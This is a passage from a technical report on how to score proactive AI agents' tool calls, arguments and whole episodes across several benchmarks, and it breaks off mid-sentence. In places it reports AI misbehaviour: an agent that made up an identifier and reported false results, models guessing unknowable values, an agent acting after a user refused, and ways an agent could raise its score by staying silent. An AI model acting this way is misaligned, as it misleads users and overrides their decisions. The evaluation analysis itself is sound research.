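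| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompt adapted from Lu and colleagues | 0.493 | 0.380 | 0.410 |

Precision is higher than recall in every row, which suggests that the models leave out needed tools more often than they add unneeded ones. Information about the user also helps an agent pick tools. On the smaller dataset with real video and audio, ContextAgent's F1 fell from 0.645 to 0.522 when Yang and colleagues removed the notes on users' identities and preferences from both training and testing.

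### When the right number of tools is zero

If a sample needs no tools and the agent calls none, the agent is correct, but F1 is 0/0 because there are no true positives, false positives or false negatives. The tester has to assign a value or drop the sample, and that choice determines how much the evaluation rewards agents for correctly calling no tools.

In a hypothetical set of ten samples, six need tools. A careful agent calls tools only on those six, with an F1 of 0.5 on each. An eager agent gets the same scores on those six but also calls tools on the other four. A silent agent never calls a tool.

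| Treatment of samples | Careful | Eager | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count 0/0 as 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Count 0/0 as 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Drop samples that give 0/0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Drop all samples that need no tool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Counting 0/0 as 1 rewards restraint, but it also ranks an agent that never helps above the eager one. Counting it as 0 gives the careful agent no credit for its four correct silences. Dropping only the 0/0 samples puts the three agents in a sensible order, but it averages the careful agent's scores over six samples and the eager agent's over ten. The clearest solution is to report F1 on the samples that need tools and, separately, how often the agent calls a tool on the samples that don't.

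Published code often assigns a value when precision or recall is undefined, without explaining the choice. OntoAligner, a library for matching concepts across classification systems, returns a precision of 0 when the list of predictions is empty and a recall of 0 when the reference list is empty. acres, a program that works with acronyms, also returns 0 whenever the denominator is 0. This may do little harm in those fields, but a tester who reuses such functions for proactive agents will count it as a failure every time an agent correctly stays silent.

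Scoring rules written for agents can give full marks when the label is empty, meaning that no tool calls are expected. Galtea's *Tool Correctness* gives 1 if the agent called all the expected tools and no others, so an agent that correctly stays silent should score 1. Google Cloud's any-order rule, read literally, would pass any agent on an empty label, even one that calls every tool it has.

Yang and colleagues don't explain how they score samples that need no tool, but one of their results rules out two methods, assuming that the model listed no tools when it stayed silent. With the prompt adapted from Lu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-7B missed a need for help on 41.1% of samples. At least 31.6% needed no help, so it correctly stepped in on at most 27.3%. Its average recall therefore couldn't exceed 0.273 if correct silences counted as 0, or 0.40 if the samples that need no tool were left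 out. The published recall is 0.454, which is above both limits.

The scoring therefore seems either to give correct silences full marks or to leave out every sample where the agent was silent. If correct silences get full marks, an agent that never acts would have an F1 equal to the share of samples that need no help, between 0.32 and 0.59, and ContextAgent's 0.626 would be less impressive than it looks. If silent samples are left out, missing a need doesn't lower the tool scores, and an agent could raise them by staying silent on difficult samples.

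### PM-Bench: pooling over a simulated week

Pooling avoids the 0/0 problem for single samples, because a correct silence adds nothing to any of the counts. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) pools the actions an agent takes over a simulated week. It tests prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later, and is adapted from Virtual Week, a board-game-style test used in psychology.

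The week has 80 steps. At each one, the agent reads a short scene, chooses one of three everyday activities to move the day along, and may select up to eight actions from a menu. The menu mixes real tasks, such as taking medicine at breakfast, with lures that nobody asked for. The week includes 81 scored tasks and 74 lures. Some tasks become due only when something changes in one of 11 hidden channels, such as the clock or email, which the agent has to check unprompted. Later messages reschedule or cancel other tasks.

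If Dₜ is the set of actions due at step t and Aₜ is the set the agent selects, then

TP = Σ |Aₜ ∩ Dₜ|

FP = Σ |Aₜ \ Dₜ|

FN = Σ |Dₜ \ Aₜ|

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here Aₜ \ Dₜ means the actions selected but not due, and Dₜ \ Aₜ the actions due but not selected.

Suppose three actions are due at one step and the agent selects two of them. At the next step, three more are due, and it selects one of them plus a lure. Together, the two steps give 3 true positives, 1 false positive and 3 false negatives, for a Set-F1 of 6/10, or 60%. If nothing is due at a third step and the agent stays silent, the score stays at 60%. If it selects a lure there instead, the score falls to 6/11, or 55%.

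Set-F1 penalises late actions more heavily than missed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Pro-Memory system of Bei and colleagues completed 57 tasks on time and 4 late, missed 20 and raised 8 false alarms. Its published score of 0.760 equals 114/150, which fits only if each late action counts as both a false negative at the step where it was due and a false positive at the step where the agent took it. If the agent had skipped the 4 late tasks, it would have scored 114/146, or 0.781. The heavier penalty makes sense for an action that does harm when late, but not for a reminder that is still useful ten minutes later.

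Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in several configurations. In one, the agent decides whether to switch on a "heartbeat", a periodic prompt to consider checking the hidden channels. In others, the heartbeat comes automatically every 60 or 30 minutes of simulated time.

| Configuration | Set-F1, mean of eight models | Set-F1, pooled over models | False positives, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 59.4% | 199 |
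| With a to-do list | 62.8% | 62.8% | 134 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 65.0% | 178 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 52.2% | 422 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 51.5% | 489 |
| Coordinator with three helper agents | 45.2% | 45.9% | 273 |

The 65.1% is the mean of all eight models with the optional heartbeat, although the paper's abstract attributes it to a GPT-5.4 agent. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that configuration, the highest score for any model in any configuration.

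With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, the models completed 15.8% of the tasks that depended on hidden channels (those other than the clock), compared with 10.0% with the optional heartbeat, but they made nearly three times as many false positives, or needless actions. The coordinator and its helpers checked the channels 1,661 times across the eight runs, compared with 130 times for the optional heartbeat, but completed only 5.0% of these tasks. Agents seem to find it harder to check the right channel at the right time and act on what it shows than to check often.

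The table also shows that the averaging method can change a ranking. The 30-minute heartbeat scores higher than the 60-minute one when each model counts equally, but lower when all the actions are pooled, which gives more weight to models that act more.

Bei and colleagues later reported scores of 0.70 to 0.76 for Pro-Memory with five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 0.760, compared with 0.727 for the best competing memory system and 0.522 without one. Part of the lead may come from feedback, because in the Claude runs Pro-Memory learned from the evaluator's verdicts after each simulated day. With GPT-4o, which ran without this feedback on PM-Bench, the lead over the best competitor was smaller (0.701 against 0.691). All these results come from the same simulated week, so differences this small may not hold in another week.

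### More than one right set of calls

Scoring against a single list of tools can count good choices as wrong. ContextAgentBench, for example, offers both a Google search and a Wikipedia search. If the label lists one and the agent finds the same fact with the other, the agent gets a false positive and a false negative. If the label lists no other tools, the F1 for that sample is 0.

The easiest way to make scoring more lenient is to ignore the order of tool calls. MLflow's *ToolCallCorrectness Judge* ignores order by default, but testers can turn on an order check. UiPath's *Tool Call Order Evaluator* scores order from 0 to 1, with a strict option, and gives the example of a system that must authenticate a user before granting access. Often only one or two such constraints matter. In the bus stop example, a tester could require the location call before the timetable call and allow the clock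 call at any point, which would accept three of the six possible orders.

When a task can be done with different sets of tools, a benchmark can store a reference list for each set, score the agent against each list and keep the best result. Merging the lists into one would penalize valid choices. Suppose an agent can find a route home with either the location and timetable tools or the location and map tools. Against a merged list of all three, an agent that uses either pair has a recall of only 2/3, and it would have to call a tool it doesn't need to get full marks. Adding a reference list can raise the best score but never lower it, so results are comparable only between agents scored against the same lists.

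A model can also judge whether the agent's tools suited the task. DeepEval offers this as an option, but the final score is the lower of the model's rating and the match with the expected tools. The model's rating can therefore lower the score for a poor choice but can't raise it for a good one missing from the expected tools. If only the result matters, Ragas recommends checking whether the agent reached the user's goal instead of which tools it used.

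### Calls that should not be made

A test of tool choice also needs tools that the agent should not call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling in ordinary assistants, includes cases in which no available tool fits the request and the agent should call none. In ContextAgentBench, all twenty tools are always available and no sample needs more than five, so each sample has at least fifteen distractors.

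Offering an irrelevant tool tests whether the agent understands what the tool is for. Tests of proactive agents also need cases where the tool is relevant but the agent shouldn't use it at that moment. PM-Bench has these, because a real task can be in the menu for hours before it is due. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues), another test of prospective memory, uses contrasting positive and negative versions of scenarios. If a tester requires both answers in a pair to be right, an agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that never acts.

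Even these tests can treat all wrong calls alike. Galtea's metric fails an agent for any unexpected call, and Galtea recommends it for uses such as workflows where safety or policy rules restrict which tools an agent may use. The metric would catch the taxi booking, but it would also fail an agent for checking the weather.

A more precise label divides tools into required, permitted and forbidden. At the bus stop, the timetable might be required, the location, clock and weather permitted, and booking a taxi forbidden without the user's approval. The agent that checked the timetable twice and booked a taxi would then fail because of the booking, with no penalty for repeating the look-up or not checking the clock. The same tool can be forbidden in one sample and required in another, for instance if the user has told the agent to book a taxi whenever the last bus has gone.

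## Scoring the arguments of a tool call

An agent scored only on tool names can get full marks for a call that does harm because its arguments are wrong. Suppose a user's train is running late and a colleague, Anna Weber, is waiting for them. The agent correctly calls the email tool but enters the address of Anna Berg, a client, as the recipient. If the agent had done nothing, the user could still have written to the colleague. Instead, a client has read about the user's whereabouts, the colleague doesn't know about the delay, and the user may believe she has been told.

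Most wrong calls are correctly formed but contain wrong argument values. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, examined the failed calls of seven leading models. Only 2.1% broke the schema, the formal description of the arguments a tool takes. The rest followed the schema but had wrong values. Inaccurate argument values were also the main kind of failure in *Agent Seer*, Apple's pipeline for generating test dialogues from tool descriptions.

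### Ways to match a value

Suppose the label for a calendar entry gives the time as "18:30". The table shows how four methods would score three values an agent might give.

| Method | "6:30 pm" | "18:45" | "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Match after normalising | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Type check (is it a time?) | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Running the call | Accept | Accept | Reject, if the calendar requires a time |

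Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It suits email addresses and stock codes, where one different character changes the meaning, but it rejects a correct time in another format. Normalising converts both values to a common form first, so that 1,500 seconds matches 25 minutes. The conversion rules can go wrong, because "05/12" means 5 December in some countries and 12 May in others.

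A tester can also store several accepted values for an argument, as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard does. When Yu and colleagues reuse its data, they count a match with any accepted value as correct. *UniACE* (2026) restates the leaderboard's other rules as instructions for an LLM judge, which require the exact function name, argument names and number of calls.

A schema check needs no reference value. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the errors such a check can catch: an argument the tool doesn't have, a missing required argument, and a value of the wrong type or outside the allowed options or range. Anna Berg's address would pass. The check would catch even less in ContextAgentBench, where the tool definitions declare every argument except one image as text, so "soon" would pass as a time.

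Free text, such as the subject of an email, usually needs a judge. *ProEvent*, for instance, uses an LLM to compare locations. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 3,000 Chinese-language requests. GPT-5.2 judged the arguments of every tool that was in both the agent's calls and the label. The judge accepts aliases and differences in format but is strict about time, so a range of dates doesn't match a single date. Three people reviewed 300 of its verdicts. They confirmed every verdict that a call was missing or unnecessary, but only 88% to 93% of the verdicts that an argument was wrong.

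Running a tool call catches argument values that the program rejects, but programs also accept many wrong values. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analysed manufacturing data. When a user asked about defects at a bonding station, the agent made up an identifier for the query. The query ran without error and returned no records, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled experiment with 72 calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

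Xu and colleagues found the same weakness when they built their labels. Their pipeline runs each proposed call and also checks its content. Without the content check, the false positive rate rose from 0% to 78%, because calls that ran successfully could still return irrelevant results. Running a call can also have real effects, such as sending the email in the email call, so such tests need a simulated mailbox.

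### ContextAgentBench's argument accuracy

Yang and colleagues count a whole sample as wrong if any argument of any tool is wrong. To compare methods fairly, they also calculate the accuracy "only for the correctly predicted tools".

The definition leaves open how the two rules combine. For example, three samples might each need two tools. In the first, the agent gets both tools and all arguments right. In the second, it calls only one of the tools, with the right arguments. In the third, it calls both tools but gets one argument wrong.

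- If the tester checks the arguments of whichever tools match, the first two samples pass and the score is 67%.
- If the tester keeps only samples in which all the tools match, the second sample drops out and the score is 50%.
- If the tester ignored the second rule and required every tool and argument to be right, the score would be 33%.

Under either of the first two readings, a missing tool doesn't count as an error, so an agent can raise its score by leaving out a tool whose arguments it would have got wrong.

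The published results suggest that the argument score most likely leaves out samples in which the agent was silent. With the prompt adapted from Lu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly stayed silent on at least 27% of samples, yet its argument accuracy was 0.019, so correct silences can't count as passes. They probably don't count as failures either. GPT-4o with ten worked examples had an argument accuracy of 0.596 but correctly stepped in on at most 63% of samples. If silences counted as failures, its arguments would have had to be flawless in 95% of those cases, which is unlikely.

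Argument accuracy is well below tool F1 in all of these results:

| Agent | Tool F1 | Argument accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt adapted from Lu and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ten worked examples | 0.553 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned without notes on the user | 0.558 | 0.398 |
| ContextAgent on Qwen2.5-7B | 0.645 | 0.459 |
| ContextAgent on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.626 | 0.448 |
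| GPT-4o, ten worked examples | 0.715 | 0.596 |

In the first three rows, tool F1 hardly changes while argument accuracy rises tenfold. The prompt in the first row contains no worked examples, so the model probably didn't know the benchmark's format for arguments. If so, the argument accuracy of 0.038 in that row mostly measures formatting and is weak evidence of whether the model would have emailed the wrong person.

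Subtracting one column from the other does not give the share of calls with wrong arguments, because F1 gives credit for a partly correct set of tools, whereas one wrong argument fails a whole sample. The two scores may also cover different samples.

Argument accuracy fell from 0.486 to 0.360 when Yang and colleagues removed the notes on users from the smaller dataset. Tool F1 also fell, as described earlier.

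### How small errors add up

All-or-nothing scoring turns a low error rate per argument into a high failure rate per task. If an agent gets each argument right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting every argument right in a call with five arguments. Its chance of getting three such calls entirely right is 46% (0.95¹⁵).

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misidentifies the meeting will get its time, place and attendees wrong together. The three calls would succeed 95% of the time if all the errors fell in the same attempts, but only 25% of the time if no two errors ever fell in the same attempt. Accuracy per argument therefore can't replace a direct count of fully correct calls.

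Yu and colleagues report both kinds of score on ParamBench, a set of calls to cloud-network services. They tell the model which tool to use, so only the arguments count. Exact match requires the whole set of arguments to equal the reference. Field-level F1 splits the arguments into individual fields and gives credit for each correct one. These are some of their results for small models:

| Model | Exact match | Field-level F1 |
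|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the paper's training and reranking | 33.1% | 79.8% |
| Hammer2.1-7b | 33.1% | 78.3% |
| watt-tool-8B | 26.6% | 61.0% |
| ToolACE-2.5-Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6% | 75.3% |

The last two models produce about the same number of usable calls, but ToolACE gets many more fields right in the calls that fail. The extra correct fields help if a person will correct the call before it runs, but make little difference if it runs unattended. Large models also fail many calls under the strict rule. On NESTFUL, a benchmark in which calls use the results of earlier calls, Claude Opus 4.7 without worked examples got 33.4% of calls fully right.

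### Conditional and overall accuracy

A tester can count the calls with fully correct arguments as a share of the calls that used the right tool, or as a share of all the calls the task needed. The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose a task needs ten calls. Agent A picks the right tool for nine and gets the arguments fully right in six, so it scores 67% on the first measure and 60% on the second. Agent B picks the right tool for only four but gets the arguments fully right in all four, so it scores 100% on the first and 40% on the second.

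| | Right tool | Fully right | Conditional accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 6 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Agent B | 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

B has the higher conditional accuracy, although A completes more of the work. Overall accuracy is the share of needed calls with the right tool multiplied by the conditional accuracy, so for A it is 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.6. Testers should report both figures, because overall accuracy shows how much of the needed work gets done and conditional accuracy shows whether the agent's main weakness is its arguments. Neither figure includes needless calls, which need a separate count.

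B's perfect conditional score may also come from an easier set of calls. If A gets the same four calls fully right, these results are no evidence that B fills in arguments better. Comparing the two agents only on calls where both picked the right tool removes this advantage.

In Xu and colleagues' results, the ranking of models by argument errors depends on the denominator. They report these errors as a share of all requests that need a tool, and GPT-5.4 does best on this measure. But they count a request with a missing tool only as a missed call, even if the arguments in its other calls are wrong, and GPT-5.4 misses tools most often. The last column shows argument errors as a share of the requests for which the model called every needed tool.

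| Model | Requests with a missing tool | Argument errors, share of all requests | Argument errors, share of requests with all tools called |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 17.1% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 17.4% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 18.5% | 21.4% |

GPT-5.4 drops from first to fourth among the study's five models. Its argument error rate is low because it has fewer chances to make such errors.

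### Partial credit

Ding and colleagues give credit for partly filled actions. Their action consistency score is the parameter match reported earlier beside ProActor's timing results. It compares each action the agent lists at a turn with the reference action of the same name:

AC = (1/n) × Σ (matching required parameters + matching optional parameters) / (all parameters of the reference action)

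Here n is the number of actions the agent lists. An action with no counterpart in the reference scores 0, and if several reference actions share its name, it gets the score of the best match. This report treats the two match terms as counts. The paper describes them as fractions, but then a perfect action with five parameters could score at most 2/5 instead of 1.

Suppose the agent lists three actions. It gets all three parameters of an account look-up right (scoring 1), gets one of the four parameters of a return label right (0.25), and lists a refund that isn't in the reference (0). AC is the average, 1.25/3, or 0.42. If the agent had listed only the look-up, AC would be 1, even though the return label would be missing. Like precision, AC doesn't penalize omissions, so it needs to be reported with recall.

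Ding and colleagues also report Max AC, the score of the best action at each turn. On the customer-service dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4 with a running record of earlier actions had an AC of 0.403 and a Max AC of 0.852. Qwen2.5-14B with reasoning had 0.423 and 0.449. The averages are similar, but Claude's lists typically contained one nearly complete action among much weaker ones. An interface could take advantage of this by showing only the best suggestion, if it had a way to identify it.

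Partial credit makes sense when someone will finish the work. A return form with four of its five fields filled in saves the user most of the typing. Partial credit also helps in training, because a score that rises with each correct field gives the model more to learn from than a long run of zeros.

Scoring a call by the share of arguments that match is misleading when the call takes effect immediately. The email to Anna Berg has the right subject and text but the wrong recipient, so it scores 67%. A payment of the right amount to the wrong account would also get partial credit. One solution is to mark certain arguments as critical, such as the recipient of a message or payment, and give the call 0 if any of them is wrong.

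A tester could also use ProActor's "pending" and "ready" labels, giving partial credit to pending actions and requiring every argument of a ready action to be right. Ding and colleagues recommend getting the user's explicit consent before any irreversible action, such as submitting an application. The user can then catch a wrong value, but the agent still deserves a low score for the mistake.

### Values that nobody stated

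In a test of an ordinary assistant, the request usually supplies most of the argument values, as in "Email Anna Weber that I'll be ten minutes late." A proactive agent has to work them out. It might take the name from a calendar entry, the address from the user's contacts and the delay from a railway app. If the calendar says only "Anna", it also has to decide which Anna.

Such values are also harder to judge. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven judge models on benchmarks for ordinary tool calling. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct arguments, then compared acceptance rates by where the value came from. On one benchmark of long tasks such as booking travel, the judges saw only the beginning of each earlier tool result. Their acceptance rate for correct values from text they could not see was 56 to 81 percentage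 points lower than for correct values they could see in the dialogue.

Missing text was only part of the cause. In another benchmark, judges who saw everything, including the default values in the tool's description, still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than correct values taken from the dialogue.

Ma and colleagues also tested four judges with the source of the correct value hidden and a wrong value left in view. The judges scored the correct value higher in only 27% to 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. A judge with this bias could penalise a proactive agent for a good inference and reward it for copying the nearest plausible name. The study didn't include the large general-purpose models from the leading companies, which may do better.

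Judges did far better with notes from a second model, which read the full history without seeing the agent's value and wrote down what the value should be and where it came from. With these notes, the same four judges ranked correct values above wrong ones in at least 98% of comparisons, even with the source hidden. But they also followed mistaken notes. When Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in the notes with a wrong one, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the benchmarks. A label with a single value carries a similar risk. If the user's message could just as well go to Anna Weber's assistant, the label should list both recipients, or the judge is likely to reject a good choice.

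As in the ProActor dialogues, an agent that acts early may not yet have the details it needs, such as an order number. It should then wait, ask, or prepare the action with the missing detail left blank. In Xu and colleagues' labels, the correct output is no call when a tool is relevant but the request lacks a required detail.

Some models fill in a parameter even when they cannot know its value. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested models with a tool that had twenty parameters, including some whose values the models could not know, such as the marker that a service issues to fetch the next page of results. Two models filled in an unknowable parameter in every call, while five others never did.

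A scoring rule can encourage guessing if a wrong value and a blank both score 0, because a guess can then raise the score but never lower it. If a right value instead scores 1, a blank 0 and a wrong value −k, an agent that is right with probability p raises its expected score by filling in the value only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 3, it should be more than 75% sure. A tester could set k at 19 for the recipient of a private message, which raises the threshold to 95%, and at 1 for the search term in a harmless look-up, which lowers it to 50%.

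The label also has to record which values the agent could have known at the decision point. If the order number comes up only three turns later, the agent should leave that argument blank, and an agent that fills in a number is guessing even if the number turns out to be right.

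## Scoring whole episodes and their consequences

An agent can get most of its steps right and still leave the user worse off. Suppose that over three days, friends in a group chat plan a dinner for Thursday, move it to Friday and then invite one more guest. An agent that keeps the user's calendar should add the event, change the date and add the guest. If it misses either the change of date or the extra guest, its recall is 2/3, but only missing the change of date makes the user turn up on the wrong evening.

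A wrong step also stays in place until somebody corrects it, and it can spoil later steps. If the calendar still shows Thursday when the agent books a taxi to the restaurant, the taxi comes a day early, even though the agent called the right tool and copied the date correctly. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on LLM agents, distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which are only partly reversible.

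Step scores can also be too harsh when the label lists only one of several valid sets of calls. Suppose the label for moving a dinner lists a single update. An agent that deletes the entry and inserts a new one leaves the calendar correct, but it gets two false positives and one false negative.

### ProEvent: keeping a timetable from chat messages

*ProEvent* scores both the steps and the result. At each time step, the agent gets the new messages from one or more chats and returns a list of *Insert*, *Update* and *Delete* operations on the user's timetable. *Insert* adds an event with its start and end times, location, participants and description, and *Update* changes one attribute of an event. The benchmark has 2,463 single steps and 1,279 cases that run over several steps.

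Two rates measure timing. The false detection rate is a share of the steps that call for no change, and the missed need rate is a share of those that call for one. Neither rate depends on what the agent changed, so deleting the wrong event at a step that called for an update doesn't raise either one. Precision and recall therefore compare the operations themselves, pooled over all steps. The multi-step scores count an event as right only if all its attributes are right, and a timetable as right only if all its events are. The test stops tracking an event once the agent gets it wrong.

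| | False detection rate | Events right | Timetables right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.5% | 47.0% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.7% | 57.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.0% | 57.3% | 26.7% |
| People | 0% | 94.4% | 90.5% |

GPT-5.1's fall from 57.3% on single events to 26.7% on whole timetables is about what we would expect if errors on different events were independent. In that case, a timetable with two events would be entirely right 33% of the time, and one with three events 19% of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to someone relying on the calendar, because a user who knows that one entry may be wrong has to check them all.

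An agent can step in at the right times and still produce a poor timetable. GPT-5.1 makes needless changes far less often than DeepSeek-R1 but gets no more events right. DeepSeek-V3.2 makes a change at nearly every step that needs none, and still misses 21.9% of the steps that do need one. Prompting it to reason first about whether a response is necessary, a method called ProCoT, cut its false detection rate to 26.5% and its missed need rate to 8.5%, and raised the share of events it got right to 56.9%. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives a false detection rate of 40.8% for the same method.

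The models also differ in which operations they get wrong:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2, recall / precision | DeepSeek-R1, recall / precision | People, recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 44.8% / 20.6% | 61.5% / 30.4% | 95.7% / 94.7% |
| Update | 39.0% / 19.3% | 61.6% / 52.3% | 97.8% / 99.2% |
| Delete | 54.1% / 38.4% | 47.3% / 97.1% | 96.9% / 100% |
| All | 46.1% / 24.7% | 56.7% / 46.3% | 96.9% / 97.5% |

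DeepSeek-R1 misses more than half of the cancellations, but its deletions are almost always correct. Most of DeepSeek-V3.2's deletions are mistakes. The two models differ by about 11 points in overall recall, but that metric does not show that DeepSeek-V3.2 regularly removes appointments the user means to keep. GPT-5.1's precision on deletions is 77.1%, so nearly one in four of its deletions is also wrong.

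Some errors occur because models read a chat as an outsider would. When the user, Jerry, writes that he won't be going to an event, models often remove him from the list of participants but leave the event in his own timetable. GPT-5.1 also tends to miss implicit requests, such as "invite the same people". On cases chosen because it had failed in this way, adding a message that prompted an update raised its recall from 56% to 88%.

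### Checking the final state

A tester can also ignore the agent's individual steps and compare the user's apps and files at the end of an episode with the state the task called for. This final-state check accepts any route to the right result, including deleting an event and inserting it again. But it covers only what the tester thought to check. An agent that emails the wrong Anna and then the right one passes if the tester looks only for the second email. The check also misses temporary errors. An agent could list a dinner under the wrong date for two days and correct it before the episode ends, but the user may have turned down another invitation in the meantime.

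PARE-Bench, the benchmark that Nathani and colleagues built on their phone simulation, applies such checks to 143 scenarios involving communication, scheduling and other everyday apps. Until the simulated user accepts a plan, the assistant can only read data, wait or make proposals. An episode lasts at most ten turns. Besides success, the benchmark records the proposal rate (the share of turns at which the assistant proposes something) and the acceptance rate (the share of proposals the user accepts).

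| Assistant | Proposal rate | Acceptance rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% |

Claude's acceptance rate is higher here than the 72.1% given earlier, presumably because it includes proposals that the user accepted after gathering more context. Claude and Gemini succeed equally often, but Gemini makes about 50% more proposals, a burden on the user that the final state doesn't show. Users accept most of Qwen's proposals despite its low success rate, so Nathani and colleagues conclude that small models have more trouble carrying out the plan than working out what the user wants.

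The paper defines success by the combined actions of the user and the assistant. That suits an assistant meant to work alongside someone, but it does not show how much the assistant contributed to the 42%. Running the same scenarios without an assistant would give the baseline.

### When the user says no

In PARE-Bench, the assistant can't change anything without permission. In *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, agents operate an emulated Android phone and can act directly, ask first or do nothing. The benchmark includes 64 proactive tasks, made by running each situation with four different users. For example, ordering a coffee when the user arrives at the office in the morning may be right for one user and wrong for another. The agent sees the time, the place, the screen and a log of the user's past actions. A simulated user answers the agent's questions from a profile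 the agent can't see.

The benchmark reports three rates:

- Act: how often the agent steps in when it should.
- Silent: how often it does nothing when it should do nothing.
- Stop: how often it gives up after the user refuses.

No model leads on all three rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest Act rate, 70.8%. Qwen3.5-397B has the highest Silent rate, 73.7%, and a Stop rate of 75.0%, but it acts in only 31.8% of the cases that call for action. The Stop rate covers only cases in which the agent asked and the user refused, so an agent that never asks has no chance to violate a refusal.

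Chen and colleagues sorted Claude's failures on the proactive tasks by cause. Unwarranted intervention accounts for 60%, false passivity (a missed opportunity) for 20%, trouble operating the interface for 15%, and acting after a refusal for 5%. Claude passed 84.4% of the easier half of the tasks and 53.1% of the harder half, which works out to 20 failures, so the four causes account for 12, 4, 3 and 1 of them. One case of acting after a refusal is too few to estimate how often it happens, but users may find this failure the hardest to forgive. A check on the final state alone could miss it if the agent went on to do something useful. The benchmark's rules catch it because they also cover the actions along the way.

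### Who had to do the thinking

An agent can finish a task but still require a lot of effort from the user. *π-BENCH* (2026) measures that effort with 100 tasks for five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each professional has 20 working sessions, and some later tasks depend on earlier ones. Most sessions start with a short request, so the benchmark tests a narrower kind of proactivity than the other benchmarks here. The agent has to discover requirements the user hasn't stated, such as a file format agreed in an earlier session.

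Every such requirement ends in one of three ways. The agent meets it unprompted, asks a question that brings it out, or does neither, in which case the simulated user supplies it. The two scores are

proactivity = (requirements met unprompted + requirements brought out by a question) / all hidden requirements

completeness = checklist items satisfied / all checklist items

Suppose a report has ten hidden requirements. The agent meets four, asks about two, and the user has to tell it the other four. Its proactivity is 60%, but its completeness can still reach 100% because it has all the information it needs by the end.

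| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Kimi completes more of the work than Seed2.0 but leaves the user to supply more than half of the requirements. In an experiment on the last task of each linked group, removing the earlier sessions lowered proactivity by 9.5 points on average but completeness by only 2.5. The agents recovered the missing information only because the user repeated it, so scoring the finished product alone would have missed most of the benefit of memory.

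Because a question scores as much as a correct inference, an agent could raise its proactivity by asking about everything, so the paper also reports the number of turns. GPT-5.4 plays the user, grades the open-ended checklist items, and has the highest proactivity of the models tested, which could also indicate bias. Experts and other models checked the judgments and disagreed in less than 4% of cases, which limits how much such a bias could matter.

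### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language models give different answers on different runs, so a single pass through a benchmark can mislead. In a check on 50 *ProEvent* cases, simply repeating the run changed the output in 8. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then over k runs

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success every time = pᵏ

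An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of succeeding at least once in three runs and a 34% chance (0.7³) of succeeding in all three. The first figure suits a task such as writing code, where someone can run the agent several times and keep the best result. Users of a proactive agent can rarely do this, since someone who doesn't know that a reminder was due can't ask for another try. The second figure is closer to what they experience. An agent that handles a daily task correctly 95% of the time has only a 21% chance of getting through a 30-day month without a mistake.

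Nathani and colleagues ran each of the 143 PARE-Bench scenarios four times. Claude succeeded all four times in 26 scenarios (18.2%), had mixed results in 61 and never succeeded in 56, so it succeeded at least once in 60.8%. Its average success rate was 42.0%. If every scenario were equally hard, that rate would give at least one success in 89% of scenarios and four successes in 3%. The actual figures are much closer together because some scenarios are harder for Claude than others. More attempts would probably help little with many of the 56 scenarios it never completed. Claude can complete the 61 scenarios where its results were mixed, but not reliably.

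For Llama, the two shares were 23.8% and 1.4%. Nathani and colleagues note that the first is 17 times the second, compared with 3.3 times for Claude, and conclude that small models are far less consistent. The ratio exaggerates the difference because it grows as the average success rate falls, even if nothing else changes. Some of the variation may also come from the simulated user, which is a language model and can respond differently each time.

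With more runs than k, a tester can use all of them. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates for a scenario are

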